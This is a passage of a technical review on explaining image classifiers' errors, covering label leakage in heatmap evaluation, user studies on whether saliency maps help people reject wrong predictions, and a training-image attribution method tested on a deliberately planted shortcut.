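To compare methods, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluation model on inputs with random parts masked, so that masked inputs would resemble its training data. They gave it the top-ranked part of each input, increasing the share shown from 0 to 100%, and recorded the log-probability of the true label. The data were heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries.

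When the explanations used the true label, many of the seven ordinary methods tested did better with part of the input than with all of it on all three datasets. An imperfect evaluation model could also cause this, but the distribution-aware methods, which cannot leak the label, did only slightly better with part of the input. Label leakage was therefore probably the main cause.

With explanations for the predicted class, the difference between the two approaches was small. The average log-probabilities for the best method of each kind were as follows, with values closer to zero being better:

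| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 | −0.069 (Grad-CAM) |
| Retinal photographs | −1.400 | −1.443 (integrated gradients) |
| Discharge summaries | −0.618 | −0.614 (LIME and a version of SHAP) |

Methods of the same kind often differed by more than this. On the retinal photographs, another distribution-aware method scored −1.879. The case for these methods therefore rests more on the leakage argument than on better scores. The evaluation model is also poorly suited to testing an explanation of a single mistake, since it may classify that input correctly.

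Despite leakage, an explanation of the true class can still properly show what evidence for wolf the photograph contained. It becomes misleading when a researcher uses it to explain the error or to show that the network "really" recognised the wolf. A simple check is to run the network on the marked region alone. If the true class scores far higher there than in the full picture, the map omits the evidence against that class.

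A signed contrast between husky and wolf is much safer than a map for wolf, because it includes the harness with the opposite sign. However, many heatmaps set negative values to zero, which removes this protection. Jethani and colleagues note that users of ordinary methods would also have to read the explanations for all the other classes, which they consider perhaps unrealistic. That is certainly unrealistic with 1000 classes, but for an error it may be enough to read the explanations for the few classes that had a real chance of being predicted.

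### Do heatmaps help people recognise errors?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help people. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), 150 online workers saw misclassified images with their correct labels and tried to pick the wrong label that the classifier had given. Workers who also saw heatmaps did roughly 10% worse.

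In a larger study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's predictions. Everyone saw the image, the predicted class and its probability. Some also saw a heatmap for that class, made either with Grad-CAM or with extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class's score. Others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw a map of the most prominent object, drawn by a program that had no access to the classifier.

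Half the unaltered images were misclassified, with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-confidence errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Shown in addition | ImageNet, errors | ImageNet, correct predictions | Dog breeds, errors | Dog breeds, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% | 85.6% | 41.7% | 75.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.4% | 89.1% | 39.5% | 77.9% |
| Extremal perturbation | 60.3% | 86.7% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
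| Most prominent object | 60.4% | 83.8% | 46.2% | 71.2% |
| Nearest training images | 63.3% | 89.3% | 33.0% | 79.6% |

On ImageNet errors, the heatmaps made no noticeable difference, and Grad-CAM did no better than a map unrelated to the classifier. The nearest training images did best, but each figure comes from only about 300 judgments, so a four-point gap could be chance. On dog breeds, people accepted most of the wrong predictions whatever they were shown, and they accepted even more with extremal perturbation or the nearest training images.

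The columns suggest that this is because explanations mostly made people more willing to accept the prediction. For dogs, they accepted 67% of predictions with no explanation and 73% with nearest images or extremal perturbation. Accepting more predictions helps when the network is right but hurts when it is wrong. Since most predictions are correct, this can also make heatmaps look useful in an ordinary evaluation. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the ImageNet results by how often each kind of image occurs, accuracy rose from 84.8% without explanations to as much as 88.8% with heatmaps.

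The study also included misclassified adversarial images. On ImageNet, people shown the nearest training images rejected 75.1% of these predictions, about four points more than people shown only the probability. The neighbours often made the mistake obvious. In one case the network classified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the lorikeets in the training images had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. For dogs, where the neighbours can look almost the same as the misclassified animal, the probability alone worked best.

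Eleven machine learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. The difference is in the same direction, but the groups were very small. Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy with three automatic scores that measure whether a heatmap covers the object. No correlation was above 0.22, but they used only correctly classified images for this analysis.

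Everyone in this study saw an explanation of the predicted class only, not of the runner-up. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later showed people similar training images from several of the most probable classes. Compared with showing examples from the top class alone, this reduced over-reliance on the classifier and improved people's decisions. Three lorikeets on their own may just look like support for the prediction, but a user who also sees bee-eaters, and finds that the bird resembles them more, has a reason to reject it.

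No one has yet run the equivalent experiment for contrastive heatmaps. Xie and colleagues only had people match maps to class names, and newer studies have tested other things. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants had to identify which object a heatmap referred to in pictures with at least two objects, which is easier than separating two names for one object. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from standard and adversarially trained networks for sufficiency and trust. Trust ratings are hard to interpret for misclassified images, because a better explanation should lower them.

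### Tracing an error to the training images

Some errors have a cause that no heatmap of the misclassified image can show. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) deliberately produced one by training a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows after putting a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often classified sheep without one as cows. For such a picture, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, the source of whatever evidence the network had, even though the missing square caused the error.

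Their method instead draws heatmaps on the training images. It first looks for training images that influenced the prediction, by comparing gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{test image}),\; \nabla_\theta L(\text{training image})\big)$$

A small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image if $S$ is positive, but would push the network further from the correct answer if $S$ is negative. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image to find the parts that most affect $S$. For the misclassified sheep, the gradient marked the red square in training pictures of other sheep.

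They also applied the method to an error they had not planned, in which a network trained on 20 kinds of object classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map marked the dog. An analyst could learn that the network's learned dog category included something close to this sheep, and could then look for more varied pictures of sheep.

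Bacha and George tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a helpful training image, took one training step on it, and measured the change in the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer significant at 70%.

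This supports the maps for helpful training images, but explaining an error depends on the harmful ones, which the test didn't include. The score also uses the true label of the misclassified image, so if that label were wrong, the score would pick out the wrong training images. A single step is also a small intervention compared with a whole training run. For the sheep, a direct test would be to mask the dog in the one picture, leave out the dalmatian, retrain the network and check whether it still classifies the sheep as "dog".
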